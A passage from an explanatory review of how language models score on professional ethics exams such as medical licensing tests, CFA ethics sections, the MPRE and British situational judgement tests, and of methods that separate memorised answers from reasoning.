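*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) pooled 120 evaluations from 41 studies, covering ten exam systems in nine languages. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored highest with 95.4 percent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 92.0 and GPT-4o with 89.4. GPT-4 averaged 82.7 percent and GPT-3.5 averaged 56.3. The meta-analysis used 60 percent as a rough pass mark, which 13 of 16 models met.

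The highest averages are based on the least evidence. GPT-4's average comes from 45 evaluations, while o1's comes from two, which together used about 650 USMLE questions. One of DeepSeek-R1's two evaluations used the Chinese exam, on which models tended to score lower. After Kasagga and colleagues adjusted for exam and language, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were about equally accurate.

Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, pooled 36 studies from 2023 and 2024 and found an average score of 72 percent across all models. Individual results ranged from 43 percent in one test of GPT-3.5 to 90 percent in one of GPT-4. Nouri and colleagues put GPT-4 at 81 percent, close to the other meta-analysis's figure, and GPT-3.5 at 60 percent. GPT-3.5 therefore just reaches the rough pass mark in one meta-analysis and misses it in the other.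 Nouri and colleagues conclude that models, GPT-4 in particular, can match or exceed medical students' exam performance. Nearly all the models in both meta-analyses came out before 2025, so these averages show how quickly scores rose but are probably too low for current models.

Neither meta-analysis reports ethics questions separately, and a model can have a very high average but still score poorly on ethics. According to AMBOSS, the section of Step 2 CK that includes ethics makes up 10 to 15 percent of the exam. If o1 scored 95.4 percent overall on that exam and all its errors were in that section, it would have answered only 54 to 69 percent of the section correctly. Errors are unlikely to be that concentrated, but in finance, where researchers have scored ethics separately, the best models do make a disproportionate share of their errors on ethics questions.

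### Ethics in the CFA exams

The CFA programme tests ethics at each of its three levels, based on its own standards of professional conduct. Level I has short, self-contained questions. Level II has questions about cases several paragraphs long, and Level III also uses cases but requires some written answers. The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks as percentages, so researchers use estimates, some of which come from online forums.

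*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on a mock CFA Level III exam with 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best with 79.1 percent, well above an estimated pass mark of 63 percent. The top models scored between about 71 and 77 percent on multiple choice and differed more on the essays. Only one of the 11 essay cases was about ethics, so a model could do badly on it and still pass comfortably. Like LegalOn's Lewis, co-author Srikanth Jagabathula cautioned against reading too much into the scores. He told PYMNTS's *AI Faced the CFA Exam, But Can It Think Like an Analyst?* that the results showed progress in reasoning but did not make the models ready for real financial decisions.

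*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate ethics scores for six newer reasoning models, all from 2025. The most recent, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came out that November. The tests were official practice exams for Levels I and II and a test-preparation company's mock exams for Level III. All six models passed all three levels. The table shows the share of multiple-choice ethics questions each model answered correctly when told to reason step by step, with its score on the whole of Level II for comparison.

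| Model | Level I ethics (81 questions) | Level II ethics (24) | Level III ethics (12) | Level II, all topics (176) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 79% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96% | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 85% | 79% | 58% | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 54% | 67% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77% | 54% | 75% | 86% |

All six models did worse on ethics at Level II than at Level I, and ethics was every model's worst topic there. About one in seven Level II questions covered ethics, but these accounted for at least a quarter of each model's errors. No model missed a Level II question in economics or quantitative methods. Longer cases may partly explain the lower ethics scores at Level II. An ethics question at that level comes with about seven times as much text as one at Level I, and a model has to work out which details matter.

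These are small sets of questions, though. GPT-5's 20 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 93 percent. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 13 right, which is compatible with a rate of about 35 to 72 percent. The Level III scores are even less reliable and can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4o, an older model that Patel and colleagues ran as a baseline, answered all 12 questions correctly, while GPT-5 missed four. The drop from Level I to Level II is more convincing because it appears in all six models.

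Patel and colleagues used a pass rule from earlier work that requires at least 50 percent in every Level II topic and 60 percent overall. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each scored 54 percent in ethics, so each would have failed with two more wrong answers, despite an overall score of 86 percent. The study has no human ethics scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the Level II ethics cases are also harder than the rest for human candidates.

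One of the Level II questions that GPT-5 got wrong concerns an analyst and his supervisor at a brokerage who develop a portfolio model for their own use. The firm's research director reviews it and tells them that it doesn't meet the firm's needs. They then show it to a pension asset manager, accept an offer of money for it, and disclose the sale to their employer. According to the answer key, neither of them violated the standards, because they had shown the firm the model first and told it about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had, because they accepted the money before getting their employer's written consent.

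Patel and colleagues class this as an error in applying a rule. GPT-5 identified the right area of the standards but was stricter than the answer key. An analyst who followed its advice would have asked for permission he didn't need, a much smaller failing than taking money he wasn't allowed to take. The exam deducts the same mark for either mistake, so a model's ethics score doesn't show whether its errors are mostly too strict or too lax.

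Ethics was not consistently a weak subject for somewhat older models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 on official mock questions. GPT-4o did better on the 60 Level II ethics questions (70 percent) than on Level II as a whole (60 percent), o1 did about the same on both (88 and 89 percent), and only o3-mini did clearly worse on ethics (58 percent, against 80 percent overall). GPT-4o did poorly on topics that involve a lot of calculation, which made ethics one of its stronger subjects. The reasoning models in Patel and colleagues' study had largely overcome that problem, which may be why their ethics errors stand out. On 42 Level III ethics questions, o1 got 76 percent, GPT-4o got 71 and o3-mini got 62.

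Yao and colleagues also gave the models passages from the official CFA curriculum, which a search system retrieved for each question. This raised o1's overall Level III score from 79 to 88 percent but hardly changed the ethics scores. GPT-4o's ethics scores stayed the same at both levels. On Level II, o1 got two fewer ethics questions right and o3-mini's score did not change. On Level III, o1 got one more right and o3-mini got three more.

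If the models had missed ethics questions because they didn't know the standards, the retrieved passages should have helped more, assuming the search found the right ones. Yao and colleagues attribute most errors across all topics to gaps in knowledge. They suggest that o3-mini may have scored poorly on ethics because the search failed to find relevant cases or because the model's ethical reasoning is shallow.

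## Tests of whether a model recalls or reasons

A model that answers D to NCBE's sample question about the chemical waste gets the same mark whether it memorised the published question and its key, matched the facts to a rule or comment it remembers, or worked out whether the exception applies.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorization as the ability to reproduce previously seen text almost word for word, which usually survives only small changes in wording. The guide does not count every correct recollection as memorization. Some recall is unavoidable, because even a human reader usually can't work out what an unfamiliar technical term means from the question alone. So it matters whether a model remembers the question or the rule, and whether it can apply the rule to new facts.

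Contamination is the presence of exam questions or their answers in a model's training data. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models, so researchers change the test and see how the models' answers change.

| Test | What researchers change | What recall predicts | What reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date split | The age of the questions | Lower scores on questions published after the model's training | Similar scores on old and new questions |
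| Altered case | A fact that decides the answer | The old answer | The new answer |
| Altered options | The correct option becomes "none of the other answers" | A familiar wrong option | "None of the other answers" |
| Rewording | The phrasing, or irrelevant text around the question | Answers that vary with the phrasing | The same answer each time |
| Graded reasons | Only the marking, which now covers the explanation | A correct letter with an explanation that doesn't fit the facts | An explanation that supports the letter |

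### Questions newer than the training data

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks for language models. One has 300 yes/no questions about what judges may do, taken from the published opinions of New York's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics. Judges ask the committee about real situations, and the state treats conduct that follows the committee's formal opinions as proper, so the answer key, like the MPRE's, rests on an authority.

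Some of the answers would be hard to guess. For example, a part-time town justice may also work part-time as an assistant conflict defender in the same county, but not as a community school liaison with the county sheriff. Someone relying on a general sense of propriety could easily get these two the wrong way round.

The opinions date from 2010, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Guha and colleagues included those from 2010 and 2021 to study leakage from opinions that were already online, and expected that most models then available had finished training before the 2022 and 2023 opinions appeared. They used ChatGPT to turn the committee's summaries into questions, and opted their accounts out of OpenAI's data collection to avoid contaminating the test.

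Even a small gap between scores on old and new questions can mean that a model has memorised many of the old ones. If a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and gets a share r of all the others right, it will score m + (1 − m)r on the old questions and r on the new ones, so m = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score). A model that scores 90 percent on the old questions and 80 percent on the new ones would therefore have memorised half of the old ones. But if the 300 questions divide evenly into old and new, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 8 points, so the memorised share could be anything from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

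The calculation also assumes that the old and new questions are equally hard. An opinion from 2022 may repeat the reasoning of one from 2010, so a model could answer the newer question by remembering the older opinion. A date split also becomes less useful over time. LegalBench has been public since 2023, so a model trained since then may have seen all 300 questions. To repeat the test on a current model, researchers would need opinions that the committee issued after that model's training ended.

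Another way to test a model on questions it hasn't seen is to write new ones. Dru Stevenson did this for LegalOn's study, so GPT-4 probably had not memorised his questions. But it could still have memorised the Model Rules and their comments, which is nearly enough to answer a new question that closely follows an example in a comment.

### Familiar cases with a changed fact

Researchers can also take a case that a model has probably seen many times and change the fact that determines the answer. Shelly Soffer and colleagues did this with medical ethics cases in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025). According to a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of them work, one well-known case involved religious parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already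 consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

They also altered an old riddle in which a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

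The altered transfusion case is easier than the original, because once the parents agree there is no conflict to resolve. A model that gets it wrong has answered a different question from the one asked, rather than failed at hard ethical reasoning. A doctor who followed its advice would be preparing to overrule parents who had already agreed. The riddle is weaker evidence, since a reader might reasonably suspect that the person asking had misquoted it. Mount Sinai's release describes the models only as commercially available and says "some" or "many" of them erred, without giving rates, so it can't show how common the problem was.

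Researchers have measured the rates more carefully with riddles and logic puzzles, which test the same habit but have no ethical content. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the stock solution to the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles, rewritten so that the answers became obvious, and every model did better on the hard originals than on the easy versions. As a control, the researchers also had models move the easy versions to new settings while keeping the logic. A model that fails the easy version but solves it in a new setting must have been misled by the familiar wording.

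In the most recent of these experiments, *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. On average they got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were still a trick.

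Fascendini and colleagues then checked whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40 percent of each and asking them to continue it word for word. One or more models could reproduce as many as 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. General ability can't easily explain this, because a more able model should do better on both.

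Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91 percent across both kinds of riddle and usually detected that the trick had been removed. Each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. So recent language models can still make this mistake, but it isn't inevitable.

### One changed fact in an MPRE question

The same method would work on NCBE's question 3, about the attorney who reports her client's accidental chemical spill. The published answer, D, clears her because of the danger of bodily harm.

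Suppose an examiner changes the waste to a substance that cannot make anyone ill but will cost the city several million dollars to remove. The exception for bodily harm no longer applies. The exceptions for financial harm don't apply either, because they require a crime or fraud in which the client has used the lawyer's services, and this was an accident she played no part in. She can't rely on Rule 1.13, because she went only to the president, not to the board. Unless some other law required her to report the spill, she is now subject to discipline, and the answer is A, because she learned of the dumping in confidence and could not reveal it without the company's consent.

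The examiner would have to reword option D in both versions, perhaps to "No, because the rules permitted her to disclose the danger to the city." The published option mentions bodily harm, which the altered facts rule out, so a model could reject it without knowing any law.

The two versions together separate candidates whom either version alone would confuse:

| What the candidate relies on | Published facts | Altered facts |
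|---|---|---|
| Memory of the published question | D (correct) | D (wrong) |
| The duty of confidentiality, without its exceptions | A (wrong) | A (correct) |
| Disapproval of the president's decision | C (wrong) | C (wrong) |
| The rule and its exceptions, applied to the facts | D (correct) | A (correct) |

Only the last candidate gets both right. Giving credit only when both answers are correct also makes guessing less useful, because the chance of guessing both is one in 16, compared with one in four for a single question.

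A good test would include a change that looks important but leaves the correct answer the same. If the employee had dumped the original waste on purpose, the answer would still be D, because the exception for bodily harm covers both accidents and deliberate acts. Without such controls, a model could do well by switching its answer whenever a familiar question looked slightly different.

### Removing the correct option

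Experts have to establish the new answer to an altered case. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposes a change that can be automated, which is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that this becomes the correct answer. A model that only associates the question with a familiar phrase will not find that phrase among the options, and has to reject the remaining options one by one.

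They tried this on more than 13,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection covering 57 subjects, and on 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models in each study.

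| Model | Questions | Original options | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical (68) | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | Medical (68) | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Medical (68) | 81% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | MMLU, in English | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini | MMLU, in English | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU, in English | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU, in English | 66% | 9% |

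Every model in both studies did worse on the altered questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would have kept its score, because the clinical reasoning had not changed. That standard is too strict, because recognising a good answer is often easier than ruling out three bad ones, so a candidate who reasons well might also lose marks. Neither study tested people on the altered questions, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison still needs to be made.

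GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9 percent also shows that the method measures something besides reasoning. Random guessing among four options would get 25 percent, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others." Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that this option is rarely correct. Students learn this too, whether or not they understand the subject.

The private questions provide some evidence of contamination. The models lost an average of 57 percent of their accuracy on MMLU but 50 percent on the questions that had never been public, as one would expect if they had memorised some of MMLU. But the two sets also differ in subject and level, which could explain the gap. Sánchez Salido and colleagues cite larger losses in the questions' original language as further evidence of contamination, but the average losses they report are marginally larger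 on the translations of both sets.

This method suits some ethics questions better than others. On most MPRE questions the rules make three options wrong, so removing the correct one leaves no acceptable answer. Medical ethics questions often ask for the most appropriate response, and when that response is removed, the second-best may become the best one left. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check each of their 100 altered questions and kept only the 68 for which "none of the other answers" was clearly correct.

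### Rewording and leading questions

A lawyer's advice shouldn't depend on how the client phrases the question. In *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this consistency, using the facts of 11 Chinese criminal cases. They asked GPT-4 and several Chinese models whether the defendant was guilty and how long the sentence should be. They then repeated the questions in equivalent words, changed the defendant's background, or put a passage of law in front of the question. Despite the paper's title, they did not ask about lawyers' professional duties.

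GPT-4 gave the same verdicts however the question was worded, but the sentences it imposed had a standard deviation of 44 months. It sentenced men to an average of 100 months and women to 53 for the same conduct, though some of that difference may be noise, since there were so few cases and answers varied so much when questions were repeated. On an exam that asked only for the verdict, GPT-4 would have appeared perfectly consistent.

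The passages of law had a larger effect on the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues expected no effect, since a trained lawyer already knows these laws. But GPT-4 convicted 40 percent of the time after a passage on the presumption of innocence, compared with 100 percent after passages on repeat offenders and on voluntary surrender. All eight models tested at this stage convicted least often after the passage on the presumption of innocence.

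The result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The passage states that nobody may hold an accused person criminally responsible before a court has given judgment. A model asked about a defendant's guilt right after reading this could treat it as an instruction and apply it literally. Zhang and colleagues assert that the passage would not sway trained lawyers, but they did not test any. The models they tested are also several generations old.

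If a model's answer changes when only the phrasing of the question does, the model can't be relying on the facts and the rule alone. But a model that has memorised the gist of a question may answer every rewording correctly, so passing this test doesn't rule out recall.

Anyone who rewords MPRE questions to test whether a model recalls or reasons has to preserve their legal meaning. A model may be correct to answer "Was the attorney subject to discipline?" and "Was the attorney's conduct proper?" differently, because NCBE defines the key terms in these similar-sounding questions differently.

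### Grading the reason

On the MPRE, candidates only have to recognise the right reason. Asking a model to explain its answer gives graders more information. Patel and colleagues could tell that GPT-5 had been too strict about the analyst's portfolio model, rather than ignorant of the standard, because they had its explanation.

Models sometimes give bad reasons for correct answers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "fortuitous correctness" for cases where a false premise happens to lead to a true conclusion. These made up under 6 percent of the reasoning steps they analysed, all from small open models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compares models' explanations with ones that medical experts wrote. It describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to the correct answer, and another in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly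 but got the answer wrong. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* also lists "reasoning error despite factual accuracy" as a type of error. These examples don't show how often such mismatches between answers and reasoning occur on ethics questions.

Explanations are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built one automatic grader for final answers, which agreed with human graders about 96 percent of the time, and another for classifying the steps of an explanation, which agreed only 71 percent of the time. Grading explanations instead of multiple-choice answers could therefore add considerable error to the score, unless people do the grading.

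A model can also memorise explanations as well as answers. Exam publishers print explanations with their answers, and Fascendini and colleagues point out that solutions to popular riddles circulate with the reasoning behind them. They argue that as more of this material enters training data, it becomes harder to distinguish a model that reasons from one that has memorised what reasoning looks like. A fluent explanation of question 3 would therefore be weak evidence of reasoning. An explanation of the altered question would be more informative, because a memorised one would still refer to people drinking poisoned water.

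### People, newer models and the value of recall

People also answer altered questions from habit, but in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment they did so less than the models. A hundred adults, each answering six questions, got 80.5 percent of the altered riddles right but only 50.5 percent of the real ones, so they mostly had trouble finding the trick. But the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which left few participants with a memorised answer. For a licensing exam, a fairer comparison would be with candidates who had spent weeks on practice questions. Some of them would probably also pick D for the harmless waste.

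Newer models may also have much less of this problem. In both studies of altered options, scores fell least for DeepSeek's R1 models and next least for o3-mini, excluding one small, old model that had scored poorly to begin with. R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also found that newer models generally lost less than older ones. The nine models that did badly on altered riddles in 2026 ran without extended reasoning, so they might have done better with it. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that instructing models to think in a structured way improved their answers to altered puzzles but did not close the gap. A current reasoning model would probably handle the case of the consenting parents correctly most of the time, but these studies do not test one on altered ethics cases.

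The third reply is that remembering rules is part of a professional's job. This is right, so a lower score on altered questions doesn't make the original score worthless. A lawyer who knows the exceptions to Rule 1.6 by heart is better prepared for a client's emergency than one who has to work them out, and a model that can supply the right exception is useful to her. But recalling a whole case along with its outcome is dangerous, because real clients' facts rarely match those of a published question. A lawyer who assumed that every chemical spill was the one in question 3 would eventually disclose information she was required to keep confidential.

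## Situational judgement tests and their answer keys

Unlike the MPRE, situational judgement tests (SJTs) can give one permitted response more marks than another, because examiners base the key on a panel's opinions instead of a rulebook. Final-year medical students in Britain sat an SJT for the Foundation Programme, the first stage of training after medical school. Doctors who later apply to train in fields such as general practice and psychiatry take the Multi-Specialty Recruitment Assessment (MSRA), which includes an SJT called the Professional Dilemmas paper. Candidates mainly compete with one another rather than try to reach a pass mark.

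*Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test* (Borchert, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) describes a question from the Foundation Programme's official practice paper. A doctor gets home after a shift and realises that she forgot to tell the next team about an urgent blood sample that somebody has to take that day. Candidates rank several actions by how appropriate they are, including going straight back to the ward to take the sample and phoning the ward to leave a message with the nurses. The answer key places the phone call among the more appropriate actions and going back among the less appropriate ones, even though going back may seem more conscientious.

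Health Education England, the health service body that ran specialty recruitment, says the Professional Dilemmas paper aims to assess professional attributes, not knowledge. Its guide (Health Education England, 2019) says a situational judgement test measures how a candidate "believes they should behave". This includes judging what to do, but not acting on that judgment or noticing the problem, which the scenario points out.

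### How examiners make the key

The experts who set the key for the Professional Dilemmas paper are general practitioners, who rank the responses to each scenario. Examiners then check how closely the rankings agree. *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)* (Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues, 2024) describes this check for the Foundation Programme's test. The check uses Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking and 0 if their rankings show no overall agreement. The minimum acceptable value is 0.5.

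For m experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). With ten experts and a W of 0.5, the average correlation is 0.44, so a question could meet the minimum W even if pairs of experts agreed only moderately on average. Sahota and colleagues say the vast majority of questions have considerably higher W values. At a W of 0.8, the average correlation would be 0.78.

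They also describe the experts' agreement as a small, early step, and say that analyses of pilot data from large numbers of candidates determine the key. UKFPO's *Understanding your Situational Judgement Test (SJT) score* (2024), from the office that runs the Foundation Programme, explains two of the statistics that examiners use to select questions. "Facility" is the average mark on a question, which shows whether it is too easy or too hard to be useful. "Discrimination" is the correlation between candidates' marks on that question and their marks on the rest of the test.

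Checking whether each question separates high-scoring candidates from low-scoring ones helps examiners find badly written questions. But it also favours questions on which high-scoring candidates agree with the key, and a candidate who saw something the panel had missed would lose marks just like one who had judged badly.

### Marking a ranking

Examiners mark a ranking by comparing it with the panel's. In the scheme that Health Education England describes, each of five options earns four marks in the right position and one mark less for every place it is away, so the maximum is 20. NHS Education for Scotland's *Foundation Trainee Pharmacist Situational Judgement Test (SJT)* (2024) describes the same method.

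A stricter method gives one mark for each option in the right position and none for a near miss. The table compares the two methods when the key is A, B, C, D, E.

| Candidate's ranking | What is different | Exact position (out of 5) | Partial credit (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | Nothing | 5 | 20 |
| B A C D E | Two neighbours swapped | 3 | 18 |
| E B C D A | Best and worst swapped | 3 | 12 |
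| B C D E A | Best option moved to the bottom | 0 | 12 |
| E D C B A | The whole order reversed | 1 | 8 |
| Random order | Average over all orders | 1 | 12 |

With exact-position marking, a candidate who swaps two neighbouring options loses two of the five marks. Nobody can score four, because once four options are in the right places, the fifth must be too. A candidate who moves the best option to the bottom but keeps the other four in order scores zero, because each of those four moves up a place. Reversing the whole order scores one mark, because the middle option stays in place, so a candidate who ranked everything backwards would score higher than one who only moved the best option to the bottom.

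Partial credit corrects this and penalises swapping the best and worst options more than swapping two neighbours. But it makes scores look high. A random ranking puts each option an average of 1.6 places from its correct position, so guessing earns an average of 12 marks out of 20, or 60 percent. Even the worst possible ranking earns 8. In Health Education England's worked example, a candidate puts the best option last and still gets 12 marks.

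Neither method accounts for how much the order matters. Ranking "call for help" last when a patient has stopped breathing is a dangerous mistake, while swapping two polite ways of raising a concern with a colleague hardly matters. Candidates also can't rank two responses as equally good, because UKFPO gives no credit for tied options.

In other SJT questions, candidates select three of eight responses. Each correct choice earns a third of the marks, and someone guessing would average 37.5 percent. Candidates don't have to rank the three, so a person who can tell good responses from bad ones but can't rank the good ones may get full marks. In rating questions, candidates rate each response separately, for example as "very appropriate" or "somewhat inappropriate".

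### How chatbots have scored

Borchert and colleagues gave the February 2023 version of ChatGPT all 75 questions from the Foundation Programme's 2023 practice paper. It earned 929 of 1,217 marks, or 76 percent, but got full marks on only seven questions (9 percent). It scored 80 percent on ranking questions, 78 percent on rating questions and 65 percent on select-three questions. The examiners published the practice paper after the model's training data ended in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have memorised the key.

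*Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on the official practice version of the Professional Dilemmas paper, which has 11 ranking questions and 11 select-three questions. The researchers asked each question once and used the free version of each chatbot, as most doctors preparing for the test probably would. The study is the most recent of its kind, but the free versions were not the strongest models available.

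| Chatbot | Ranking | Select three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 64% | 82% | 71% |
| Microsoft Copilot (model not disclosed) | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 58% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 58% | 79% | 66% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 55% | 79% | 64% |
| Grok (Grok 4.1) | 49% | 76% | 59% |
| Average | 57% | 80% | 66% |

The differences between chatbots were not statistically significant, and their ranking might have changed in a second run. The difference between formats is more convincing because every chatbot scored at least 17 points higher on select-three questions.

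In 2023, ChatGPT did better on the ranking questions, and Borchert and colleagues suggested that language models might be suited to prioritising. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that models struggle with it. Differences in marking explain much of this contradiction. Borchert and colleagues gave partial credit for rankings, as the real examiners do, while Ahmed and colleagues gave credit only for options ranked in exactly the right position. The next table rescales each score so that guessing is 0 percent and full marks is 100 percent.

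| Study | Format | Score | Score from guessing | Share of the way to full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borchert and colleagues | Ranking, partial credit | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Borchert and colleagues | Select three | 65% | 38% | 44% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Ranking, exact position | 57% | 21% | 46% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Select three | 80% | 38% | 68% |

ChatGPT's 80 percent in 2023 and the six chatbots' 57 percent in 2026 are both about halfway between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score. This adjustment for guessing is rough, because the two studies used different questions and a near miss counts for more under partial credit. It suggests that the newer chatbots are better at picking out the good responses, but it doesn't suggest that they have become worse at ranking them.

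Ahmed and colleagues published every chatbot's score on every question, so it is possible to estimate what the real examiners would have awarded. Between them, the chatbots gave 54 rankings of five options. Eleven matched the key exactly and 21 had a single pair of options swapped. Partial credit would have given the chatbots an average of 65 to 88 percent on these questions, depending on how far apart the misplaced options were. That range includes ChatGPT's 80 percent from 2023, so the two studies can't show whether chatbots have improved at ranking.

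The practice paper and its key have been online since 2023, so these chatbots may have seen both in training. Ahmed and colleagues did not test for memorisation. None of the six chatbots scored close to 100 percent, so none can have memorised the whole key, but they may have remembered parts of it and could do worse on unpublished questions.

American results look better, partly because researchers can compare them with applicants' scores. In PREview, an SJT from the Association of American Medical Colleges, medical school applicants rate the effectiveness of each response separately. *Ethical and Professional Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 7 out of 9 on the practice exam, at the 92nd percentile of applicants. GPT-3.5 scored 6, at the 76th percentile, and the average applicant scores 5, at the 56th. The researchers counted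 more than 95 percent of both models' answers as correct, so a few answers may account for the difference between the 76th percentile and the 92nd.

No such comparison is possible for the British papers. UKFPO reports an average score of 39.85 out of 50 for 2020, but it scales SJT scores to have the same average and spread as candidates' marks for their performance at medical school. The average therefore doesn't show that students earned 80 percent of the available marks, or that they did slightly better than ChatGPT. UKFPO doesn't publish the formula for converting marks into scores, and Borchert and colleagues had no students' results on the practice paper. Health Education England's successor hasn't published results for the MSRA practice paper either.

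### What a lost mark means

A model that disagrees with the key may have judged badly. Borchert and colleagues describe a question about a medical student who has probably obtained details of the scenarios in an upcoming exam. In the key, encouraging her to tell the medical school is "very appropriate", and telling her that her educational supervisor will hear about it is "somewhat appropriate". ChatGPT rated the first "somewhat inappropriate" and the second "inappropriate". Its stated reasons were that a doctor's role was to support the student, not "to police their behaviour", and that asking her to come forward might be premature. The answer is kind to her but takes no account of the students who will sit the exam without the details. Most doctors would probably agree with the key.

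The question about the blood sample is different because answering it requires knowledge of British wards. ChatGPT ranked going back to the ward as the best action and marked down the phone call because the nurses might not have the information or authority to act. Whether it was right depends on who is on the ward in the evening, what nurses there can do, and how quickly a message would reach the doctor on duty. A doctor who has worked on a British ward would know these things. A sensible doctor from another country might give the same answer as ChatGPT, and an afternoon's induction could correct that answer. Ahmed and colleagues likewise suggest that candidates for the Professional Dilemmas paper need to draw on experience of working in the health service.

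A model may also lose marks because it disagrees with the panel on a question that has no settled answer. Borchert and colleagues found some of ChatGPT's explanations for its "wrong" answers reasonable, and thought many candidates would prefer them to the official ones. They cite reports that experts differ significantly over which answers are correct.

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) measured how often doctors disagree about medical ethics questions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 wrote 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. The models answered all the questions, and twelve physicians from various specialties and countries answered a random tenth.

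| Pair | How often they chose the same answer |
|---|---|
| Two physicians | 55.9% |
| A physician and a model | 57.9% |
| Two models | 76.8% |

A physician was therefore about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician. If examiners had used the twelve physicians' most common answer to each question as the key, the average physician would have scored between about 60 and 77 percent, given how often the physicians agreed. The exact score depends on how the minority answers were distributed. A score of 66 percent on such a test would not be evidence of poor judgment.

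The physicians probably disagreed more than an exam panel would. Soffer and colleagues had asked the models for ambiguous questions, and kept the ones on which experts disagreed, which the makers of an SJT discard. The physicians also worked in different countries, with different laws and customs. But some of the disagreements were about ordinary matters. When an adolescent asked for advice on sexual health, all three models would have kept the request confidential, while some physicians would have made exceptions because of the possible risks. An examiner who dropped every question like this would lose hard cases, as the MPRE's examiners do.

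Soffer and colleagues suggest that models' consistency could make them useful consultants on ambiguous cases, but this follows only if the models agree because they are right. They may agree because they learned from much the same text, in which case consulting three models is little better than consulting one. Soffer and colleagues also consider the possibility that the physicians disagreed because several conflicting values can be equally valid. If so, a consultant who always gave the same answer would hide a choice that the doctor and patient ought to make.

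The six chatbots in the 2026 study did not share one consistent disagreement with the British panel, which would have made them lose marks on the same questions. The correlation between two chatbots' scores across the 22 questions averaged only 0.40. Only Claude got full marks on two of the ranking questions, and only Grok did on another. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each chatbot answered once. Ahmed and colleagues say that their data can't separate a difference in values from other explanations, such as misread questions or the strict marking. Doctors could help to distinguish these explanations by judging the chatbots' reasons without seeing the answer key.

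### Whether SJT scores predict how people work

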